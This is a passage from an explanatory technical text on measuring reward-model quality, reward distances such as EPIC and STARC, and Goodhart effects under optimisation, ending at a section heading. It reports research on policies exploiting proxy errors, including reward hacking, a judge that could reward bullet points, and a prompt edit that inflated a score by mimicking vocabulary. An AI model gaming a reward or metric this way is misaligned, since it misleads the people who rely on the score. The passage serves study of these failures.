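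*Potential shaping* is another harmless change. It assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose an agent goes from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal, with rewards of 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9. If the midpoint has a potential of 5 and the other states have 0, the rewards become 4.5 and −4, but the discounted total is still 0.9. The agent can't collect the midpoint bonus repeatedly by going back and forth, because shaping adds −5 to the reward for returning to the start, which discounts to −4.5 and cancels the bonus. In a task without a fixed end, shaping changes the total from a given starting state by the same amount for every policy, so the order of the policies stays the same.

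Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called **EPIC** that ignores both kinds of change. It begins by converting each reward function R to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

The capital letters are states and actions drawn at random. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for leaving s in both the first and third terms, and since the third has a minus sign, the changes cancel. The second term does the same for s′, and the last removes any constant. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions, the *coverage distribution*, and converts it to a distance:

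D = √( (1 − ρ) / 2 )

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

Gans's example of three answers involves a single decision, so there is no shaping to remove and only the correlation matters. The true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting their mean leaves 0.267, −0.033 and −0.233. The proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, which become 0.04, −0.10 and 0.06. Multiplying the pairs and adding gives 0.0107 + 0.0033 − 0.0140 = 0, so the correlation is zero and the distance is 0.71. With the base policy's weights instead of equal weights, the correlation is 0.88 and the distance is 0.25. Doubling every proxy score and adding 5 would make the raw errors more than ten times as large without changing either distance.

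### What the EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove that if an agent uses the best policy for the proxy instead of the best policy for the target, its loss is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the target's rewards. K is again a largest ratio, this time between how often either policy makes a transition and how often the coverage distribution includes it. The numbers are rarely useful in themselves. For a grid with 100 squares and 4 actions, covering all transitions equally guarantees only that K is at most 40,000. At γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the distance could then be 64 million times ‖R‖. The theorem does establish that the loss goes to zero as the distance does, provided that the coverage includes what the policies do.

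In experiments, the distance was much more informative than this bound. Gleave and colleagues used a simulated maze in which a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. They learned rewards by four methods and measured each reward's distance from the true reward. They trained new policies on the learned rewards, both in the original maze and with the wall moved. They used either random movement or a mixture of random and expert movement for the coverage distribution.

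| Reward used for training | Distance, random coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
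| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, a small distance predicted a good policy in both mazes. The researchers designed the Mirage reward to make the method fail. It matches the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random movement rarely reached that spot, so Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did, yet it produced one of the worst policies. Mixed coverage revealed the problem because the expert's movements often took the point past the wall and random movements then took it away from the goal.

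### Bounding the loss from above and below

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, find two faults in EPIC. Its bound measures the loss against the size of the rewards, but the relevant comparison is with the difference in value between the best and worst policies. When the rewards are large and that difference is tiny, an agent can lose nearly everything it could have gained even if the EPIC distance is small. EPIC can also assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies identically. For example, one reward function might give an action 0 or 2 with equal probability, depending on where it leads, while another always gives it 1. The expected reward is the same, but EPIC can treat the two functions as different.

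STARC is a family of distances that correct for this as well as for shaping. Each one converts both rewards to a standard form, divides each by its size and measures how far apart the results are. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every distance d in the family, if the proxy ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, switching from π₁ to π₂ loses at most U × d of the target's range. They also prove that some such switch loses at least L × d of that range. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment. A small distance is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss, and the distance is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

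Geometry helps explain why both bounds hold. If we treat each policy as a point, each reward function rises fastest in one direction, as in the theorem on unhackable proxies. STARC in effect measures the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's.

Suppose the possible policies form a disc of radius 1, on which the target ranges from −1 to 1, and the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's is 10 degrees. The best policy for the proxy has a target value of cos 10° = 0.985, so fully optimising the proxy loses less than 1% of the range. But a move straight across the disc, at right angles to the proxy's direction, leaves the proxy score unchanged and can lower the target by 2 × sin 10° = 0.35, or 17% of the range. Such a move exists unless the angle is zero. The distance between two arrows of length 1 at the 10-degree angle is also about 0.17.

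The researchers compared distances on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.856 for one STARC distance and 0.873 for another. It was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD, a variant of EPIC that takes account of where actions can lead.

STARC distances are harder to estimate when there are too many states to list. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped version of itself. The distance should have been 0 on a scale from 0 to 2, but they estimated 0.90, probably because random sampling errors add to the distance instead of cancelling. The estimates still put four altered rewards in the expected order, from the shaped version to the negative of the true reward at 1.71. So the estimates can help rank proxies, but an estimate of 0.9 on its own does not show that a proxy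 is bad.

### Comparing rewards from few observations

To remove shaping, EPIC averages over transitions from each state to every other, including many that nobody has observed. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of starting square, action and next square, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square will see fewer than 400. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) proposes a distance called SRRD for such cases. SRRD averages mostly over transitions that follow the pattern of the observed ones and adds terms to cancel the shaping that would otherwise remain. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit on the error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

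On samples from pairs of equivalent rewards, for which the distance should be zero, SRRD approached zero faster than EPIC or DARD as the samples grew. When the agent could move only to adjacent positions, the samples covered less than 10% of all combinations, and EPIC did hardly better than comparing the rewards without correction.

In another test, a program predicted which agent a reward function belonged to from the most similar labelled examples. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 combinations of task and reward type, and than DARD in 24. On StarCraft II game scores, for instance, its accuracy was 76.5%, against 67.4% for EPIC. Its advantage was smaller for rewards the researchers inferred from behaviour than for those they specified by hand. Both tests assess whether SRRD can identify similar rewards, not how much target value an agent would lose by optimising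 one reward in place of another.

### The need for a target to compare with

All three distances require scores from the target, and Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest using a more expensive proxy as a stand-in, much as other experiments use a gold model. EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, so

D(proxy, target) ≤ D(proxy, stand-in) + D(stand-in, target)

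If a reward model is 0.05 from the stand-in and the stand-in is 0.10 from the target, the reward model is at most 0.15 from the target. But estimating the 0.10 requires at least some scores from the target.

They also suggest comparing reward models trained by different methods or on different data, and placing more trust in those that fall into a large cluster. Agreement is some evidence that the models are right, but it is weaker evidence if they share blind spots.

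## Testing a proxy on held-out judgements

When developers have no scores from the target, they usually test a proxy by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing achieves 50%.

Public benchmarks apply the same test to shared sets of judgements. RewardBench, the first for reward models, has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Its harder successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), has one good answer and three worse ones for most prompts.

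### Equal accuracy, unequal loss

Ranking accuracy treats every misordered pair the same, however much the two answers differ in value. Suppose a prompt has eleven answers, worth 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. One proxy ranks them correctly except that it puts the worst answer first. Another reverses the order of the five worst answers and ranks the rest correctly. Each gets 10 of the 55 pairs wrong, so both have an accuracy of 82%. An optimiser that picks the top-ranked answer would get one worth 0 with the first proxy and one worth 1 with the second.

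The difference is smaller under light selection pressure. If someone draws two different answers at random and keeps the one with the higher score, the first proxy's mistakes reduce the value of the answer kept by 0.10 on average, and the second's reduce it by 0.036.

Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. The reward model in Gans's example gets two of the three possible pairs wrong. Its accuracy is still 92% on pairs of different answers drawn from the base policy, because that policy rarely gives the worst answer.

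There is one case in which accuracy would be enough. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider a proxy that equals the target plus independent noise, where both follow bell curves. If σ_u is the standard deviation of the target and σ that of the noise, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(σ_u/σ)/π

share of a proxy gain that is real = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ²)

Half of any gain in proxy score is then real at an accuracy of 75%, and about nine tenths at 90%. Actual proxies deviated from this curve. The gold score hardly fell as selection grew stronger with one gold model, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy.

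### Whether accuracy predicts the result of training

Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, each with a different share of the labels reversed at random. Each model took a turn as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies. The researchers optimised an 8-billion-parameter language model against every reward model, by best-of-n and by PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured each result as

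(gold score after optimising the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising the gold model − starting gold score)

A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, and a negative ratio means that the policy got worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly. Proxies of nearly equal accuracy still produced quite different policies. The set-up probably also makes accuracy look like a better predictor, since random label reversals add noise but do not teach a reward model a consistent bias towards, say, long answers.

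Held-out accuracy has been a weaker guide for reward models in practical use, where it seems better at ruling out bad models than at choosing among good ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models, reports that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poor policies, but the one with the highest score did not always lead to the best. Four of the reward models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, scored between 92.0 and 95.2. The largest produced the best policy on a chat benchmark after scores were adjusted for style. The smallest raised the chat score mainly by making answers longer, and its policy did about 3 points worse on a mathematics exam. The three-point gap on RewardBench did not show how serious this weakness was. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* even reports a negative correlation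 between RewardBench scores and training results among the top models.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two judge models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. The judges had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Wrong reason, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reason, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
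| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% | 36.9% | 62.4% |

The researchers then used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on science, coding, instruction following and general tasks kept improving with Qwen3-14B but collapsed with RRM-32B.

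The last two columns may explain why. They show how many of a judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation. In one example, a judge rightly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained by such a judge could earn reward by adding bullet points.

Across all the judges in the study, accuracy correlated with the trained policy's average score at only 0.22 to 0.38. The share of pairs on which a judge got both the verdict and the reason right correlated with that score at 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this difference comes from one judge, RRM-32B. Among the six other judges whose results Lai and colleagues list, the correlations are 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter measure. Checking the reasons still helps among these six, but its main benefit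 in this study was to expose how badly RRM-32B failed.

A benchmark may also cover the wrong subject. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a policy with each of 17 reward models and tested the policies on tasks about particular cultures. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a translation of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in results (r² below 0.1), compared with more than 60% for the researchers' own benchmark, CARB. CARB's 8,576 prompts concern the customs, values, safety norms and idioms of ten cultures, so they are much closer to the final tasks. This is a reason to match the benchmark to its intended use, but it does not make CARB better for other purposes. A second general benchmark also adds little, because scores on general benchmarks can be highly correlated. In *RewardBench 2*,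 which used a different set of 17 reward models, scores on any two of five general tests had correlations of 0.89 to 0.98.

Even a test that matches the proxy's use may not closely predict the proxy's results in that use. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of good answers in which only one suits the particular user. Across six reward models, accuracy on these pairs had a rank correlation of 0.26 with later results under best-of-n and 0.37 under PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, although Ma and colleagues call their correlation strong.

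Sometimes the more accurate reward model does train the better policy. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026), the search agent trained with the more accurate of two reward models had about ten percentage points more of its results in the top three of seven grades. But which of two reward models is better can depend on when training stops. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained with a fine-tuned judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size was at 542.

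### Why a perfect ranking can teach slowly

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses *policy-gradient* methods, which sample answers and make those that score above the policy's average more likely. These methods depend on how far apart the scores are, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. If a reward model gives all the likely answers nearly the same score, the policy barely changes, even if the model ranks them perfectly.

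*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower limit on the time a policy takes to improve by a given amount. The limit scales as the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, the minimum time becomes ten times as long. To test this, the researchers squeezed a gold model's scores together without changing their order. The resulting proxy was 100% accurate but improved the policy more slowly than less accurate proxies did. Early in training, one proxy did better than the unaltered gold model. With longer training, the gains from imperfect proxies levelled off sooner and could reverse. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate proxy is always optimal for it.

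In the same experiments, a reward model's accuracy depended on where the test answers came from. A reward model trained only on other models' answers ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs from the policy. One trained only on the policy's answers ranked 63% of the other models' pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly. A benchmark built from other models' answers would favour the first, yet Razin and colleagues found that reward models of that kind worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

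Wen and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent benefit from testing on answers by the model they were optimising. The results may differ because the two teams made their proxies differently. Randomly reversing labels should damage a reward model's judgement of all answers about equally, whereas training it on answers from one source leaves it weak on answers from other sources.

### Harmful, harmless and helpful errors

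Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, sort a proxy's errors by what they do to policy-gradient training:

| Error in the proxy | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy may end up giving the bad answer |
| A bad but likely answer gets a middling score | Harmful: the policy may get stuck on it for a time |
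| An answer gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's average | Usually harmless, unless it is the best answer |
| A very unlikely answer gets the wrong score | Harmless for a limited time |
| A mediocre but likely answer gets a low score | Helpful: the policy avoids getting stuck on it |

The last row is the surprising one. In the simplest version of the theory, each answer has its own adjustable weight, and a higher weight makes the answer more likely. During training, the weight of answer y grows at the rate

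π(y) × (r(y) − average r)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability and r(y) its reward. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, and a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3. The remaining probability is spread thinly over many bad answers with a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.44. If the policy trains on the true rewards, the best answer's weight grows at a rate of 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 and the mediocre answer's at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, about 26 times as fast. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the best answer at first becomes less likely.

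Once the mediocre answer has nearly all the probability, the average reward is close to 0.8. The best answer is then only 0.2 above average, and its growth rate is 0.2 multiplied by a tiny probability, so training stalls.

If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best answer's weight then grows at a rate of 0.02 while the weights of all the others shrink, so the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is unlikely enough at the start. Their proof covers a single prompt and answers that share no features. If the mediocre answer resembles the best one, learning the mediocre answer can help the policy learn the best one.

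They also tested the idea on a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Each prompt came with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. When the model could already meet one constraint much more often than the other, a separate reward of 0.5 for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while a reward for meeting both at once could teach it both. Either reward usually worked when the constraints were similarly difficult, and in some cases where their difficulty differed, the separate rewards worked better.

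The guarantee for unlikely answers weakens quickly as training continues. For a fixed limit on how far the error can shift the policy, the highest initial probability allowed for the wrongly scored answers shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In Gans's example, the bad answer is unlikely at first but eventually becomes the most likely.

This theory leads to a modified measure, *harm-aware accuracy*. Ordinary accuracy counts an error whenever the rejected answer scores at least as high as the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy does not count the error if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average for that prompt, since such an answer will probably not become more likely. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The error counts if the average is 0.3 but not if it is 0.5.

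Shang and colleagues trained each of four language models three times with each of 13 reward models, and measured the gain in the score a separate gold model gave them. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, and choosing the reward model by it usually lost less of the possible gain. But no version of accuracy reached a rank correlation of 0.4 with the gain, and some correlations were negative. Giving more weight to likelier answers did not consistently help. The researchers suggest that rankings may carry too little information about the target, and that benchmarks often lack the relevant prompts and answers.

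### A test protocol

These results suggest testing a proxy on the answers an optimiser will find and measuring more than accuracy. A practical test of a reward model has seven steps.

1. Take a few hundred prompts from those the policy will train on. Shang and colleagues found accuracy on RewardBench 2 much less predictive than accuracy on the training prompts, and Wen and colleagues found that rewording the test prompts weakened the link with PPO results.

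2. Sample about 16 answers to each prompt from the current policy, with the same settings as in training. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) recommends this number. Add answers from a policy that has already undergone optimisation against this proxy or a similar one, because the base policy may almost never produce the answers that do the damage.

3. Ask people or a stronger judge to compare answers without seeing the proxy's scores. Use some of the labels on random pairs and the rest on the answers that the proxy scores highest. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average scores miss disagreements among high-reward answers, which affect optimisation most. For PPO, Wen and colleagues got the best predictions from pairs that set a top answer against a middling one.

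4. Report accuracy separately for each source of answers and for the high-scoring ones, with a margin of error. At an accuracy of 75%, 300 independent pairs leave a margin of about 5 percentage points either way.

5. Report what the mistakes cost. If the judge can give ratings, use it like a gold model and report how much higher it rates its own pick from the 16 answers than the proxy's.

6. Report how widely the proxy's scores vary within each prompt, along with harm-aware accuracy. If the proxy is a judge that gives reasons, check a sample of its correct verdicts for wrong ones.

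7. Measure which traits the proxy rewards. To compare a new reward model with an old one, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* takes the difference between their scores for each answer and calculates its covariance with traits such as length, prompt by prompt. A positive covariance predicts more of the trait after training with the new model. Editing answers to add or remove a trait is a useful second check.

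The same calculation works for quality and a single proxy's score, but the sign of their covariance can change with the policy. In Gans's example, it is positive under the base policy and negative among answers chosen by best-of-19. This is another reason to include answers from an optimised policy.

If a developer has the resources for one more check, a short trial run with the intended training algorithm is better than best-of-n alone. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally under best-of-n, but policies trained with two of them soon deteriorated under PPO.

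## Why optimisation makes the error grow

A proxy that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the option an optimiser chooses. If two options are equally good and the proxy overrates one of them, the optimiser will choose the overrated one. The more options it compares, the more the proxy is likely to overrate the one it chooses.

This is one form of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Here the proxy is the target, meaning the quantity people are trying to raise.

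### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens.

In the **regressional** form, the proxy equals the target plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise. A company that hires the best of 100 applicants on a test will usually get someone who was able and lucky. Choosing the top scorer is still right, but the company should expect that person's ability to be lower than their score. A second test with independent errors would give a fairer estimate of their ability, and a more accurate first test would reduce the problem.

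In the **extremal** form, the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. A trial of doses up to 20 milligrams might show that patients improve with every added milligram, even though 200 milligrams would kill them. The remedy is to stay within the range where somebody has checked the proxy, or to collect data outside it. The omitted features that an optimiser drives to their lower bounds are a related case.

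The **causal** form arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the target. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' marks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports that a prompt edit raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. Someone can avoid this failure by finding out why the proxy and target are correlated before intervening. Choosing among existing options without altering them also avoids it, but does not avoid the first two forms.

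The **adversarial** form involves other agents with goals of their own. In a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people responded by breeding them. This form is very difficult to prevent. Keeping the measure secret or rewarding something people cannot produce cheaply can help, but a capable adversary may find a way round both.

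### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call the regressional form the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. Suppose three options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, the average is about 2.

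Differences between the options' true values reduce the expected disappointment, but slowly. If the three true values are spaced 1 apart, the expected disappointment is still 0.54, even though the best option is chosen 73% of the time. *The Optimizer's Curse* originally gave the expected disappointment as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse*, traced to a mistake in their simulation.

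Their remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. If true values vary around a known mean and everything is normally distributed, the best guess's distance from the mean is only a fraction of the estimate's distance. That fraction is the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, which is also the fraction of a gain in proxy score that is real.

Suppose true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1, while an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 8 shrinks to 0.33. Shrinking the estimates therefore reverses the order of the two options. If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them lowers expectations without changing the choice.

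Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, calls the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law *Goodhart's curse*. An AI that optimises a proxy for human values will tend to select options that the proxy overvalues, even without trying to exploit its errors. In one of his examples, five actions are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five others are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. Someone who picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the −$20 actions about nine times in ten.

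The Bayesian correction would prevent this, but only if the variances are known. Yudkowsky objects that a search over a very large space will also find any options whose uncertainty the AI has underestimated.

### When the error is normal

Suppose the proxy equals the target plus an independent error, and the target and error are both standard normal. The proxy then has a variance of 2. The highest proxy score among 100 options averages about 3.55, of which about 1.77 is real value and 1.77 is error. The split is even because the target and error have the same distribution and equal weight in the proxy.

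| Options | Proxy score of the pick | Target value of the pick | Target value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The error in the chosen option grows with the number of options, and the ideal proxy loss rises from 0.45 to 1.13. But the target value also rises at every step. An error of this kind makes the proxy overestimate the chosen option's value, but it never makes more optimisation harmful.

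### When the error has a heavy tail

This result depends on how rare large errors are. If the target value and the error are both normally distributed, extreme values of either are so rare that a very high score usually combines a good target value with a fairly large error. A score of 10 is about 70 billion times as likely to come from a target value of 5 and an error of 5 as from an average target value and an error of 10.

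An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose this probability is 1/x³, a *power law*. An error above 10 then occurs once in 1,000 draws, whereas a target that follows a standard normal distribution exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. Almost every score above 10 is therefore due to error.

A small example shows the difference exactly. Half of a chatbot's answers are good, with a target value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. The proxy score is the target value plus an independent error, and the user keeps only answers that score above a threshold. The table gives the share of the kept answers that are good, for a standard normal error, an exponential error with a mean of 1, and an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x above 1.

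| Threshold | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 89% |
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 66% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

To pass a threshold of 10, a good answer needs an error above 9 and a bad one needs an error above 10. Under the normal distribution, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10. Under the power law it is only 1.4 times as likely, so a high score is weak evidence of quality.

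*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern holds whenever the target is bounded and the error is independent of it. As best-of-n draws more options, the target value of the option it picks approaches the maximum if the errors are normal, levels off if their tails are exponential-like, and returns to the base policy's average if their tails are heavy. A higher correlation between proxy and target delays the decline and makes it smaller, but does not prevent it.

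The decline may also come too late for a test to detect. In simulations with up to 512 draws, Gui and colleagues found that the target clearly fell with very heavy tails at all six levels of correlation they tried. With a milder heavy tail, the target was still rising at 512 draws, although the theory predicts that it will eventually fall.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between proxy and target among options whose proxy score exceeds a high threshold. It calls Goodhart's law *weak* if this correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, and *strong* if it becomes negative. With normal errors, the correlation approaches zero extremely slowly. With power-law errors and a bounded target, it becomes negative, because a worse option needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and the larger the error needed, the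 further a power-law error tends to exceed it. If the target has a heavier tail than the error, the correlation approaches 1 and the proxy works very well.

They estimate that with a power-law error, selection can become counterproductive once the selected share falls below about √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the overall correlation. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 would be safe only for choosing roughly the top half, and one with 0.99 for the top 14%. Choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits do not apply to every heavy-tailed error. In another of their examples, where the target also follows a power law, the formula gives a limit of one in 256, but selection starts to become counterproductive only at about one in four million.

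### Why a KL penalty may not help

Developers use a KL penalty to keep the optimised policy near the base policy, where they hope the proxy stays reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail completely when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy. In that case, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

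The proof constructs such a policy by making very high rewards slightly less rare. It picks a large threshold t and raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The cost is approximately

KL ≈ (c/t) × log[ (c/t) / P₀(reward > t) ]

where P₀ is the probability under the base policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t rises.

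If a reward exceeds x with probability 1/x³ and c is 10, then at t = 10,000 the policy raises the frequency of rewards above t from one in a trillion to one in 1,000. This raises its average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the average reward rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.0003 nats. The divergence for best-of-2 can be as high as 0.19 nats.

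With a standard normal reward, the same trick requires more KL divergence as t grows. A gain of about 1 requires 5 nats at t = 10 and 50 nats at t = 100, whereas moving the whole distribution up by 1 requires only half a nat. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any light-tailed quantity, a limit on KL divergence also limits the possible gain, and the gain goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

This second result also applies to the target. If the target is light-tailed and the policy stays very close to the base policy, the target value can barely change, while the proxy reward can be enormous. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart* because all the benefit of optimisation is lost, although the actual proxy loss is about zero. The argument does not require the error to be independent of the target. It carries over to language models because a model builds its answer one piece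 at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text.

If the target and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the target has no upper limit, the best policy's target value grows without limit as the weight β of the KL penalty shrinks to zero. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to e^(proxy/β). Since the proxy is the sum of the target and the error, e^(proxy/β) equals e^(target/β) × e^(error/β). Because the target and the error are independent, e^(target/β) raises the target just as it would if there were no error.

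Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an optimiser that picks at random among all options above a threshold, so the problem is not specific to KL. They do not expect every heavy-tailed reward to produce a catastrophic policy, because many other policies also score well and training may find one of those instead. They consider the danger greater when developers hold KL at a fixed level, because a policy can then raise its reward by making rare exploits more extreme while the quality of its other answers falls.

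Penalising *Rényi divergence* instead of KL can remove the loophole. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average probability ratio between the new policy and the base policy, whereas KL is the average of the logarithms of the ratios. In the power-law example, the policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats has a Rényi divergence of 13.8, and the one with 0.0003 nats has 18.4. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In the paper's experiments, Rényi penalties also kept the proxy closer to a gold model than KL penalties did. Limiting the proxy reward does not by itself guarantee that the target improves.

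### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) with each model, and 16,000 texts from the chatbot Llama 7B-chat with Starling. The Pythia model's scores and Starling's scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normally distributed. The distribution of Starling's scores on random strings was ambiguous.

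Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best one they found was far too improbable under Llama for a policy to exploit it while staying close to Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in two models, but they do not rule it out. The search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A light-tailed score does not strictly imply a light-tailed error, although Kwa and colleagues think exceptions are unlikely. The tail may also differ between prompts, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026) estimates it separately for each one.

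The larger problem is that we can't tell from scores alone whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, with 32 answers per prompt and a way to check correctness. In six combinations, all involving writing code, the top eighth of answers by score was worse than average. With a reward model listed as Starling-7B, which may not be the version that Kwa and colleagues tested, best-of-32 produced correct code 16.5 percentage points less often than picking at random. A measure of the spread of the top scores predicted such failures worse than chance (AUC 0.355).

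### When the error depends on the target

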